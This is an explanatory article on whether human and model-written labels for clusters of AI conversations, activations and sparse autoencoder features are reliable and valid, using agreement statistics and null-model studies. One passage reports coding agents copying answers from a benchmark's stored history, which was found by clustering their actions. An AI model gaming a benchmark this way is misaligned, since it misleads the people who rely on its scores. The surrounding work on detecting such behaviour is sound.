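# How reliable are human labels for machine-discovered behavior clusters?

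## What are machine-discovered clusters, and how do they get their names?

Cluster analysis sorts a set of objects into groups, or *clusters*, that nobody defined in advance. Researchers apply it to language models because there is too much material to read, including millions of conversations, the individual actions of software agents, and the numbers inside a model while it works. The algorithm identifies each cluster only by a number. A person or a language model then looks at some members of, for example, cluster 7 and gives it a short name or description, such as "debugging code" or "checking an earlier step". This is the cluster's *label*, and most people who later use the results see little else.

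### Transcripts, activations and features

Groups of texts are the easiest clusters to picture. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A standard algorithm called k-means groups these vectors. The analyst picks a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. One of the thousands of resulting clusters is labelled "Roleplay as Dungeon Master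 for tabletop RPG adventures".

The same method works on a language model's activations, the vectors that each layer produces for every token (a word or a piece of one) as the model processes text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent that navigates a small grid with a key and a locked door. They averaged the activations at one layer over each sentence of the agent's reasoning, compressed the results, and ran k-means with k = 12. The members of such a cluster are still sentences that a person can read, but they are grouped together because the model was in a similar internal state when it wrote them, and their wording may have little in common. Whoever names the cluster has to infer that state from the sentences.

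A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces a different object, called a *feature*. The SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation x as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. It has two parts:

```
encoder:  f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
```

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of f is either zero or the strength of one feature. The matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimizes the squared error between x and its reconstruction x̂ plus a penalty on feature activity. Because of the penalty, typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the usual size of an SAE as 16,384 to 262,144 features. To find out what a feature stands for, someone collects its *activating examples*, the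 text passages on which it is active. For example, a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to stand for mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to stand for typing errors.

K-means puts every item into exactly one cluster, but a sparse autoencoder feature can be active faintly or strongly and alongside others, so whoever labels it must also decide how much activity counts. The training objective also doesn't reward features for being easy to name. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure is a separate matter.

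### From a group to a name

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) explains its naming procedure in unusual detail, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted to describe a model's reasoning as a sequence of phases, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it solved competition mathematics problems.

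Researchers form clusters before naming them, and forming them involves several choices. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took activations from one middle layer and trained a small network to compress them, at each token, into 128 numbers from which the next token's 128 numbers are easy to predict. This compression tends to drop detail that does not help the prediction. They then subtracted the average, scaled every vector to length one (which discards its size), fitted k-means with 64 clusters, and merged those into 12 broader groups. They chose 64 and 12 partly to give "enough resolution for meaningful cluster names", though they write that these values are not essential and that other choices only make the vocabulary finer or coarser. Still, when researchers choose a grouping partly for ease of naming, easily named clusters are weaker evidence that the clusters are natural units.

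Researchers routinely make choices that shape the clusters. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, map the actions of coding agents so that human reviewers can spot misbehaviour. They compared five ways of flattening the data into a two-dimensional map and kept the one with the most interpretable clusters. Before that step, a language model summarises each action's general purpose and removes details of the particular codebase, because otherwise the actions might group by project instead of by intent. Researchers who use k-means must also choose the number of clusters in advance, and the method returns groups without interpretable labels (*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, 2025). *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival method that works in text throughout, and calls the process of turning summaries into vectors,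 then clusters, then words again "convoluted and lossy".

Next, someone has to decide which members to show. Ustaomeroglu and Qu drew their examples from 3,000 documents (3,894,453 tokens) that they had not used to fit the clusters. For each cluster they selected up to 100 "prototypical" stretches of text and up to 50 typical ones, each with some surrounding context. A stretch is prototypical if its margin, the similarity to its own cluster centre minus the similarity to the next closest centre, is at least 0.15. The average margin is between about 0.08 and 0.10 in the five groups with published statistics, so the prototypical examples, which were to count most in the naming, are clearer than the average member. The examples can also be a small share of the cluster. Cluster C16 holds 1.8% of the tokens, or about 70,000, in stretches that average 5.4 tokens, so 150 stretches of that length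 would cover little more than 1% of it.

Clio instead gives the naming model 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are nearest its centre. Random sampling represents typical members more fairly, but a sample of 50 can easily miss a small subgroup.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then gave GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, the evidence for all 64 clusters and 12 groups in a single call and asked for a short name and a one-sentence description of each. They required contrastive cluster names, meaning names that set a cluster apart from its neighbours. Contrast makes labels more useful to someone choosing between them, but it also pushes each label towards what is peculiar to the cluster and away from what most of its members share. The model had to name every cluster, whether or not its members had a theme. In Clio, the instructions for naming the higher levels of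 the hierarchy add that clusters which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". That rule is sensible for a safety team that fears missing something, but it biases the names towards harm, which is a problem for a reader who wants to know how common harmful use is.

Published traces leave out much of the remaining evidence. The naming model was given each cluster's share of the tokens, its typical run length and its margins, but a reader of a labelled trace sees only a name and a colour. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's full picture of one solution, every token has the solid colour of its group whatever its margin, so a token that barely belongs looks the same as one at the centre.

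Finally, people reason from the names. Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave a language model the groups' names, their one-sentence descriptions and the order in which the groups occurred, but not the text itself, and had it describe what GPT-OSS-20B had been doing. Other models compared this account with one written from the text and rated the similarity at 5.74 out of 10 on average, just under the scale's definition of moderate overlap. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of four countries, starts from 500 clusters per country and merges them into between 36 and 53 topics. It then sorts the topics into ten themes, such as Religion or Health, by matching keywords in the labels, without using the conversations themselves. A cluster of prayers labeled "daily devotions" would therefore count as Religion only if the keyword list included "devotion".

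### Whether the group is real, whether the name fits, and whether others would choose it

It is easy to run these questions together, since a convincing label seems to settle all of them at once.

Whether a cluster is a real group depends partly on what "real" means. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster and could not have one, because people cluster for different purposes. Some want to discover distinctions that exist independently of the researcher, as biologists do with species. Others only want to divide a large dataset into manageable parts. Even when the purpose is discovery, data alone are not enough to establish which groups are real. For example, men and women are real categories, but their answers to a given attitude survey may not differ at all.

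Okcu and colleagues tried two clustering algorithms on their sentences. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and may leave items out, set aside 77.1% of the sentences as noise, whereas k-means must assign every sentence to a cluster. They kept k-means for its complete coverage, then measured how well its clusters matched independent labels for each sentence's function. The score was 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They therefore referred to the clusters by number in their quantitative analysis, a practice worth copying. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as "fundamentally a continuous manifold", in which k-means marks out neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood can still have a good name, just as "green" is a good name for part of the spectrum, even though neither has a sharp boundary.

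Cohen and colleagues test whether a cluster is coherent separately from whether its label fits. In one of their tests, a judge sees several conversations from one cluster and one from another, and has to pick out the one that doesn't belong. This test doesn't use the labels, so it measures only the grouping. In another test, the judge sees conversations from one cluster and the descriptions of all the clusters, and has to find the matching description. A coherent cluster with a bad label would pass the first test but fail the second.

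Experiments on the 64 clusters give evidence both for and against the accuracy of their names. Ustaomeroglu and Qu asked GPT-OSS-20B to add the numbers from 1 to 11. Without intervention, it added them one at a time. When they pushed its activations towards cluster C35, "known formula retrieval", it used the formula n(n+1)/2, as one would expect from the name. Pushing its activations away from cluster C32, which was active during the step-by-step addition, also made it use the formula. But C32 is named "factor exponent bookkeeping", and adding 1 to 11 involves neither factors nor exponents. The broader group that contains C32 is named "explicit enumeration and verification", which fits well. GPT-5.4 seems to have named C32 after the kind of enumeration in its clearest examples.

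Different people might give the same cluster different names. Both prototypical examples that the paper prints for C16 are the same three-token stretch, in which the end of the formatting marker that opens the model's final answer is followed by the asterisks that begin bold type. One person might call this "start of the final answer", another "formatting symbols", and a third "switch from private reasoning to public reply". All three names fit the examples, but they suggest quite different things about the model. The names came from a single call to one model, so the study doesn't show how much a second attempt would have differed.

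### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is whether repeating a procedure with other people, samples or settings gives the same result, and *validity* is whether the result is true of the thing it is supposed to describe. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error harms reliability by scattering results, while systematic error harms validity by pushing them all in the same direction. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating human-AI systems, notes that "measures can be reliable but still not be valid."

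Raters can agree on a label that is wrong for most of a cluster. As an invented example, suppose a cluster holds 1,000 transcripts in which the assistant's reply opens with an apology. In 300 of them the assistant is declining to give medical advice, and in the other 700 it is correcting a sum or apologising for a late parcel. Three raters each see the ten transcripts nearest the centre, which all happen to be medical refusals. Working alone, each rater writes "refuses medical questions". They agree perfectly, and three more raters shown the same ten transcripts would very likely agree with them, but the label is wrong for 70% of the cluster. No measure of agreement can reveal this error, including kappa (the usual measure, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance), because the error comes from the sample that all the raters saw.

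In an ordinary annotation task, such as marking emails as spam, somebody defines spam before the work starts, and annotators can check a disputed email against that definition. Even then the correct answers are mostly missing, since nobody would pay for annotation if they had them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) gives this as one reason why researchers fall back on agreement, which is easy to calculate. A cluster has neither correct answers nor a prior definition. The only exact statement of what belongs to C35 is "whatever lies closest to centre 35", which is a fact about 128 numbers, so its label cannot be marked right or wrong in the way that "spam" can. Kim and colleagues say the same of SAE features, and they use consensus between several automatically written explanations as a substitute for correct answers.

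Tamkin and colleagues built an artificial answer key by generating 19,476 synthetic conversations on topics they had fixed in advance. Clio assigned these conversations to the right broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio works when distinct topics exist, but weaker evidence about real traffic, where, by their own account, different kinds of conversation blend continuously into one another.

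A label can be treated as a claim to test. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature's description "a hypothesis about its behavior" and consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. They also want the label to predict where the feature will and will not be active in text that nobody consulted when writing it, and to distinguish the feature from similar ones. Zhong and colleagues had a more practical test. Reviewers had interpreted one cluster of agent actions as copying answers from a coding benchmark's stored history. When the maintainers removed that history, the score of MiniMax-M2.5, the model that stood out most in the cluster, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

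## Do different people give the same cluster the same name?

To find out, researchers have to ask several people to name the same clusters independently, then compare the names. More often, they ask an easier question, such as whether a cluster means anything at all or whether a language model's label for it is accurate, and report how much the answers agree. These results are useful as long as the reader keeps track of which question the raters answered.

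### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of clusters on which two raters give the same answer. It can look impressive simply because nearly all the answers are "yes". *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept their own proportions of answers but handed them out at random:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
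```

Suppose that two raters look at 100 clusters and say whether each one is meaningful.

| | B: meaningful | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meaningful | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: not | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 90 of the 100 clusters, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater said "meaningful" 90% of the time. If they had done so at random, both would have said "meaningful" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the clusters and "not" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The 15 clusters that at least one rater rejected help explain the drop from 0.90, because the raters agreed on only 5 of them.

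Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If the same raters had agreed on 45 meaningful clusters and 45 meaningless ones, and split the last ten as before, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. A kappa from a collection where almost everything looks meaningful is therefore hard to compare with one from a balanced sample.

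*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters. For each cluster, it computes the share of rater pairs that agree. If three raters split two to one, for example, one pair in three agrees. It then averages this share over all the clusters and calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers. For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, a 5 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 5 against a 4.

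Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Its boundaries are only conventions, with 0.41 to 0.60 called "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 called "substantial".

### Comparing names that people write freely

Kappa needs a fixed list of possible answers to calculate how often two raters would agree by chance, but people usually name clusters in their own words. If one person writes "debugging code" and another writes "fixing a program that crashes", they agree, but a string comparison finds no match.

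Researchers can have a judge decide whether two names mean the same thing, but the result depends on how strict the judge is. Counting the words that two names share is quicker and more repeatable, but "refuses medical questions" and "answers medical questions" share two words out of three and mean opposite things. Researchers can also give raters a list of names to choose from, which makes kappa usable again. But someone has to write the list, and it hides any disagreement that would have appeared if the raters had named the clusters themselves. A short, coarse list also produces more agreement than a long, detailed one, so the measured reliability depends partly on the researcher's choice of list.

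More than one name can also be correct for the same cluster. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) imagine a group of words that are first names of players in the German football team, all at the start of a sentence. Their scheme gives this group four tags: German origin, football, first name, and first word of the sentence. Two annotators who wrote "footballers" and "German first names" would both be right, but most ways of comparing names would record a disagreement.

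### Whether a group means something

Dalvi and colleagues studied clusters from inside BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences and took the vector that BERT's final layer produced for each. They then repeatedly merged the closest groups until 1,000 clusters remained. Three annotators examined 279 of these, chosen at random. For each cluster, they saw the sentences the words came from and a word cloud, in which more frequent words appear larger. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, named it. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, grammar or form, so a cluster of two-digit numbers qualified. If a cluster had a sibling in the merging process, the annotators also judged whether the two would make a meaningful group together.

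In the final answers, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) and 142 of the 187 combined pairs (75.9%) were meaningful. The paper reports an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which it calls "substantial" agreement.

These figures, from a table in the appendix, compare each annotator with the consolidated answer the team reached after resolving its disagreements, not with another annotator. Each annotator helped produce that answer, so agreement with it will usually be higher than agreement between two people working separately.

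The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much better. Each annotator differed from the consolidated answer on about 8% of the clusters. If consolidation meant taking the majority's view, a cluster could have at most one dissenter, so about 25% of the clusters would have had one. Two annotators would then agree with each other about 83% of the time. But they said "yes" to nearly nine clusters in ten, so they would agree about 80% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.2 or a little less. The team may instead have settled disputes by discussion, with the majority sometimes giving way. Even if it gave way every time, the kappa between annotators would be just under 0.6, so the reported 0.61 is close to the best case.

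The annotators also shared a list of labels, which started empty. The team added each finished label and showed the list to the annotators in the next round, partly to save time. This makes the wording more uniform. It may also affect the yes-or-no question, because an annotator who has just seen "ice hockey" will find it easier to recognise a cluster of hockey terms. A "yes" from the third annotator in a late round is therefore not fully independent of the labels others wrote earlier.

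Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave their annotators much more freedom. They studied an image classifier that recognises bird species, using photographs of 12 species. For each photograph, they picked out the few internal features that contributed most to the classifier's decision. They then made an activation map for each feature by highlighting the region of the photograph responsible for it, which gave them about 1,500 maps. Five people each sorted the maps into groups that made sense to them and chose their own names for the groups. They could leave out any map that looked like noise.

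Another measure of whether a map has a meaning is whether a person chooses to name it. The annotators made similar choices about which maps to name. In an average pair, both people named 79% of the maps that at least one of them named. Most often, all five annotators named a map, and the second most common outcome was that nobody did. For most species, an annotator left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed.

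An overlap of 79% overstates the agreement, because two people who each name most of the maps will overlap a good deal by chance. If each annotator left 30% of the maps unnamed, the overlap corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.84 and a kappa of about 0.6. Unnamed maps were also not always meaningless. Some highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others made sense to the annotator but went unnamed because the instructions ruled out groups that applied to only one or two images.

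*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used a careful design but did not measure agreement between raters. It tested whether a new kind of SAE, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, produced features that were as easy to interpret as the usual kind. Raters saw features in random order, without knowing which SAE they came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven raters judged 192 from another.

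Those numbers work out to one rating per feature, so no two people judged the same feature and kappa can't be calculated. This hardly matters for comparing the two kinds of SAE, which was the original purpose, because each rater judged features from both kinds and differences in strictness cancel out. The new SAEs scored slightly higher, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 (p = 0.06).

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether some raters rated features higher overall than other raters did. The differences were significant for one model (p = 0.03) and for both models together (p = 0.01), but not for the other model alone (p = 0.13). The combined result is hard to interpret because the raters saw the two models in different proportions. They say only that the tests weakly suggest a difference, and conclude that this kind of labelling still has a significant subjective component. Having some of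 the raters judge the same features could have shown how large that component is, without adding any work.

Interpretability researchers often report the percentage of features that are interpretable, and this figure depends on how strict the rater is. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected 30 random features from each layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small language model and judged 80% of them interpretable on average, with a range of 60% to 97% between layers. With 30 features, a result of 80% has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way from sampling alone. That margin doesn't include the further shift that a stricter or more generous rater would cause. Kissane and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that human judgement may be flawed.

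### What the group means

The BERT study reports no agreement figure for the names themselves; both of its kappas measure agreement on yes-or-no questions. A figure for the names would have been hard to interpret, because annotators who draw on the same list will often write the same label even if they would have chosen different words alone. The instructions also told annotators to consider meaning first, grammar second and other properties after that. Of the 174 different labels they produced, 152 describe meaning and only one describes position in the sentence. Some of that imbalance may come from BERT, but some must come from the instructions. Telling annotators what to consider first makes them more consistent, but it does not show that meaning is the basis of the cluster.

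Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured agreement on names in the bird study. Each annotator had sorted the maps into their own groups, so the researchers first paired one person's groups with another's to make the overlap as large as possible. With one-to-one pairing, 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's, such as "wing" with both "open wing" and "body". Because the pairings were chosen to maximize overlap, even random groups would score well above zero.

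They then compared the names of the one-to-one matches, counting names such as "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Weighted by the number of maps, 57% of the matches had equivalent names. When one name only had to cover part of the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye", the figure was 98%.

So the annotators seldom contradicted each other outright. Their disagreements were mostly about how much to include. One person named the brightest spot on the map, perhaps the eye, and another named the whole lit region, perhaps the head. The 98% is on the high side because a rule that accepts "wing" as a match for "wing and eye" would also accept "bird" as a match for almost everything. Neither percentage subtracts chance agreement, and birds have so few parts with everyday names that two people will sometimes both write "wing" by luck.

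The share of equivalent names also varied widely by species, from 30% for the green-tailed towhee to 98% for the red-winged blackbird. For Brewer's blackbird, one pair of annotators had only equivalent names and another pair had none. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the exact meanings of the names vary between annotators and "should not be trusted", although the broader relations between the names are more reliable.

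This matters because the paper uses one annotator's names to summarise how the classifier recognises each species. For the black-capped vireo, 88% of the classifier's decisions have the explanation "eye", which suggests that it looks at almost nothing else. But annotators gave equivalent names to only 35% of the matched groups for that species. A summary based on another annotator's names might well have used "head" instead, which would make the same classifier seem less surprising.

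Experts can also differ over level of detail, even when they only rate an existing name. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that predicts from intensive-care records whether a patient will die. Each feature combines a few clinical measurements with the periods in which they matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the labels, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated a sample of 30 labels from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("accurate and clinically meaningful"). They saw the same kind of evidence as Claude had: the three main measurements, the feature's association with death, and up to ten patient records.

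The clinicians rated the labels highly, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 and no ratings of 1, but they agreed only modestly on individual labels. The weighted kappas for pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, and two ratings of the same label differed by 0.77 points on average.

High averages and low kappas are compatible. Most ratings were 4 or 5, so chance agreement was already high, and kappa depends on whether the clinicians gave their few low ratings to the same labels, which they mostly did not. The paper reports that "all three raters" scored 16 labels at 4 or above, although four clinicians took part. If each clinician had given out the same number of high scores at random, between 12 and 16 labels would have met that standard by chance, depending on which three clinicians are meant. The averages are fair evidence that the labels are acceptable as a set, but one clinician's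 rating of one label is weak evidence about that label.

Six labels got a 2 from at least one clinician, often because the label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock due to heart failure), when the measurements could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. Some clinicians seem to have treated this as a small inaccuracy and others as a serious one. This is the same kind of dispute as "eye" against "head", but here the more detailed name adds a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support.

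The same paper also reports much lower kappas that are easy to confuse with these. In a separate exercise, the four clinicians read 50 pairs of written explanations of a patient's predicted risk and judged which explanation in each pair was better, with ties allowed. Their Fleiss' kappas were 0.04 for clinical reasoning, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness to the model's analysis. These kappas measure agreement on which explanation is better, so they are not evidence about the accuracy of the labels. Yeo and colleagues attribute the low values partly to the clinicians' very different use of ties. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none.

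### Is the first question really easier?

People probably agree more readily on whether a group means something than on what it means. The most direct test would ask the same people both questions about the same items. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *From Input to Output*. They built an AI agent that describes SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. For each feature, the agent describes the text that activates it, the words that become more likely when researchers amplify it, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and, when amplified, make "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

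Two researchers with experience of SAEs checked the descriptions of 40 features. Neither saw the other's answers or the system's own scores. They rated how plausible each described connection was from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. They agreed on whether the description passed for 37 of the 40 features, a kappa of 0.83. They also classified each connection as "equivalent" if the feature responded to and promoted the same concept, "shift" if it led from one concept to a related one, or "break" if there was no clear link. They agreed on only 28 of the 40 classifications, a kappa of 0.58.

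Careful people could plausibly disagree over these labels. The paper gives "equivalent" to a feature that is active on construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". It gives "shift" to one that is active on tourism and promotes destinations like Malibu and Kauai. Yet both features lead from a general subject to particular examples of it.

For these labels, a kappa of 0.58 with 70% raw agreement implies a chance agreement of about 0.29. With three labels, chance agreement can fall below one third only if the two raters use the labels in different proportions. So the researchers probably had somewhat different ideas of where one label stops and the next begins, in addition to any mistakes on individual features. This difference affects how to read one of the paper's main results, that 70.7% of 215 features are a "shift" or a "break". A language model assigned those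 labels and the team reviewed them. A reviewer with a broader idea of "equivalent" would have found a lower percentage.

The difference between 0.83 and 0.58 fits the expected pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 40 features, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.10, so a gap of 0.25 could be partly due to chance. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, which balances the passes and failures. As in the example of the 100 clusters, balance tends to raise kappa. For the easier question, both researchers judged whether the same finished description was plausible, which is not quite the same as judging whether the feature means something. Neither had to come up with a meaning, and two people who accept the same description might have written quite different ones.

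The bird annotators did have to find their own meanings, and their results support the same conclusion. A typical pair overlapped by 79% in what they named, while 57% of their matched groups had equivalent names. Correcting for chance turns the 79% into a kappa of about 0.6. It would also lower the 57%, by an amount that depends on how often each person wrote "wing" or "eye". A gap would probably remain, but it is likely to be smaller than the one between the raw percentages.

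The BERT study is harder to reconcile with this pattern. If its annotators' agreement was about 0.2, they agreed less on whether a cluster meant anything than Liu and colleagues' two researchers did on the kind of connection. This doesn't refute the pattern, because the questions, the material and the balance of answers all differ. But the pattern rests on comparisons within two small studies, and people won't necessarily agree on whether a cluster means anything just because that is the simpler question.

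Some of the pattern also comes from the questions themselves. Whether a cluster is meaningful has only two or three possible answers, but a cluster can have any number of names, and people who agree on a broad category can always disagree on a finer one. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for "bird part" being easier to agree on than "upper edge of the left wing". A figure for agreement on names therefore means little unless readers also know roughly how detailed the names were.

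None of these studies used clusters of AI conversations or agent transcripts, so their results apply to such clusters only by analogy. It is easy to see that a group of words consists of two-digit numbers, or that the bright patch on a photograph is a wing. There is some reason to expect less agreement on names for groups of transcripts, because these names often involve a guess about why the model acted as it did. Raters can differ about that even when they agree on what the transcripts contain.

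Raters can agree that a group is meaningful but disagree completely about what it means. Three raters could each have in mind a different one of the three plausible names for Ustaomeroglu and Qu's cluster C16, and all say that the cluster was meaningful. A study that recorded only those answers would report perfect agreement. A stricter count would treat two yeses as agreement only if the names also matched. For the bird study, that count is the product of three averages: the 79% overlap in which maps people named, the 78% of those maps that fell into matching groups, and the 57% of matches with equivalent names. By this count, a typical pair of annotators agreed on roughly 35% of the maps that at least one of them had named.

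## Do people also find names for groups that have no meaning?

When raters say that a group is meaningful, their answer is informative only if they would not say the same about a group whose members have nothing in common. People tend to see patterns in noise, which psychologists call apophenia. To measure how much this affects labels, researchers can fill some groups at random and have raters name them in the same way as the real ones. A deliberately meaningless comparison like this is called a *null model*.

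### Forty clusters of Twitter biographies

Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short text using large language models*, ran this comparison on the short self-descriptions in Twitter users' profiles. They collected 38,639 biographies of up to 160 characters from people who had used the word "trump" or the name of Donald Trump's account over two days in September 2020.

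They divided the biographies into ten clusters in four different ways:

- Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a topic model, which looks for sets of words that tend to occur together. Each biography went to one topic.
- Doc2vec turns each biography into a vector, using only what it can learn from the biographies themselves. A Gaussian mixture model, a relative of k-means that lets clusters differ in shape and size, then grouped the vectors.
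- MiniLM, a small language model trained on a large amount of other text, also produced vectors, and the same kind of mixture model grouped them.
- The null model put every biography into one of ten clusters at random, which comes to nearly 3,900 in each.

Thirty-nine reviewers, all American and native English speakers, went through the 40 clusters in random order without knowing which method had produced each one. They saw each cluster's top ten words and 20 of its biographies, then wrote a name of fewer than ten words, or "None" if they thought no name was possible. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the name summarised the whole cluster, whether the top words fitted together, whether the biographies fitted together, and whether the words summarised the biographies.

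MiniLM's clusters scored highest on all four ratings, typically with a 4. LDA's clusters also scored higher than the random ones, and doc2vec's scored lower. But the random clusters scored well enough that, as Miller and Alexander point out, any one method's ratings would have looked like a success without the others for comparison.

The top words were the least useful evidence. Reviewers rated the top words of the random clusters highly, and ratings differed little between the four methods. This is probably because a random tenth of the sample has almost the same common words as the whole sample. In these biographies, the common words include "Trump", "MAGA", "God" and "proud", which fit together well. Doc2vec has a similar problem, with "MAGA" and the American flag emoji among the top ten words in every cluster. A list of frequent words can therefore be coherent because the sample has a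 theme, even if the cluster has none.

Miller and Alexander also counted the words that were much more frequent in a cluster than in the whole sample. Each MiniLM cluster had between 129 and 270 such words. The random clusters had at most two each, and six of doc2vec's ten clusters had none. This count separated real clusters from random ones far better than the reviewers' ratings of the top words.

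A real method can score below random if it groups people by properties that readers hardly notice. Miller and Alexander found that doc2vec had done this when they inspected its clusters. One cluster consisted of biographies with rare words. Twenty people who have only rare words in common would look like a jumble, whereas 20 people picked at random from this sample at least look like people who argue about politics. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a group is arbitrary. One of MiniLM's clusters had 191 distinctive words, yet the reviewers overwhelmingly left it unnamed. The same could easily happen with clusters of a model's activations, because a model need not group its inputs by properties that people can see.

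### Confidence in a name and consistency between names

A reviewer's confidence is an opinion about their own name. Whether other people would choose that name is a separate matter, which Miller and Alexander measured by counting words:

```
consistency of a word    = times it occurs in the reviewers' names for a cluster
                           / number of reviewers
consistency of a cluster = consistency of its most frequent word
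```

If 26 of the 39 reviewers used "family" once in their names for a cluster, and no other word was as common, the cluster would score 26/39, or 0.67.

MiniLM was well ahead on confidence, but the four methods were much closer on consistency. The two measures can differ because people can be confident in a name that nobody else would pick, or 39 people can all write "political" while feeling unsure about it.

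The formula can underestimate agreement because it treats "democrat" and "liberal" as unrelated, and even "political" and "politics". It can also overestimate agreement because it counts "None" as a word like any other. Unless someone removes the "None" answers first, a cluster that everybody refused to name would get a perfect score.

Individual reviewers' ratings were also less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. In the supplement to the preprint *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), Miller and Alexander report intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 and call the agreement excellent. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the clusters, rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. These figures are for the average of all 39 reviewers, and the standard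 conversion to a single reviewer gives only 0.19 to 0.24. Few projects have 39 people to name each cluster, and one person's confidence poorly predicts another's.

A more serious problem with the null model is that everyone in the sample had mentioned Trump, so a reviewer who named a random cluster "political" was partly right. Miller and Alexander acknowledge that such names reflect a real signal in the data. Their study therefore can't measure how often people name pure noise. It is better evidence that people mistake what all the data have in common for the meaning of one cluster. If someone drew 20 transcripts at random from a coding assistant's logs, several people might well agree on the name "debugging code". The name would be true of most of the transcripts but wouldn't explain why they were grouped together.

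If everyone called ten clusters "political", the names would be perfectly consistent but would not distinguish the clusters. Miller and Alexander therefore also measured how much the names for each cluster differed from those for the most similar other cluster.

They repeated the naming with ChatGPT, 39 times for each cluster, and told it to answer "None" if a cluster seemed to be a random mixture. ChatGPT never answered "None", and in one run it named both a doc2vec cluster and a random one "Mixed Political Sentiments". Its names were more consistent than the reviewers' names, as expected from a single model. Its names for the random clusters were also less distinctive, which is appropriate because those clusters were alike.

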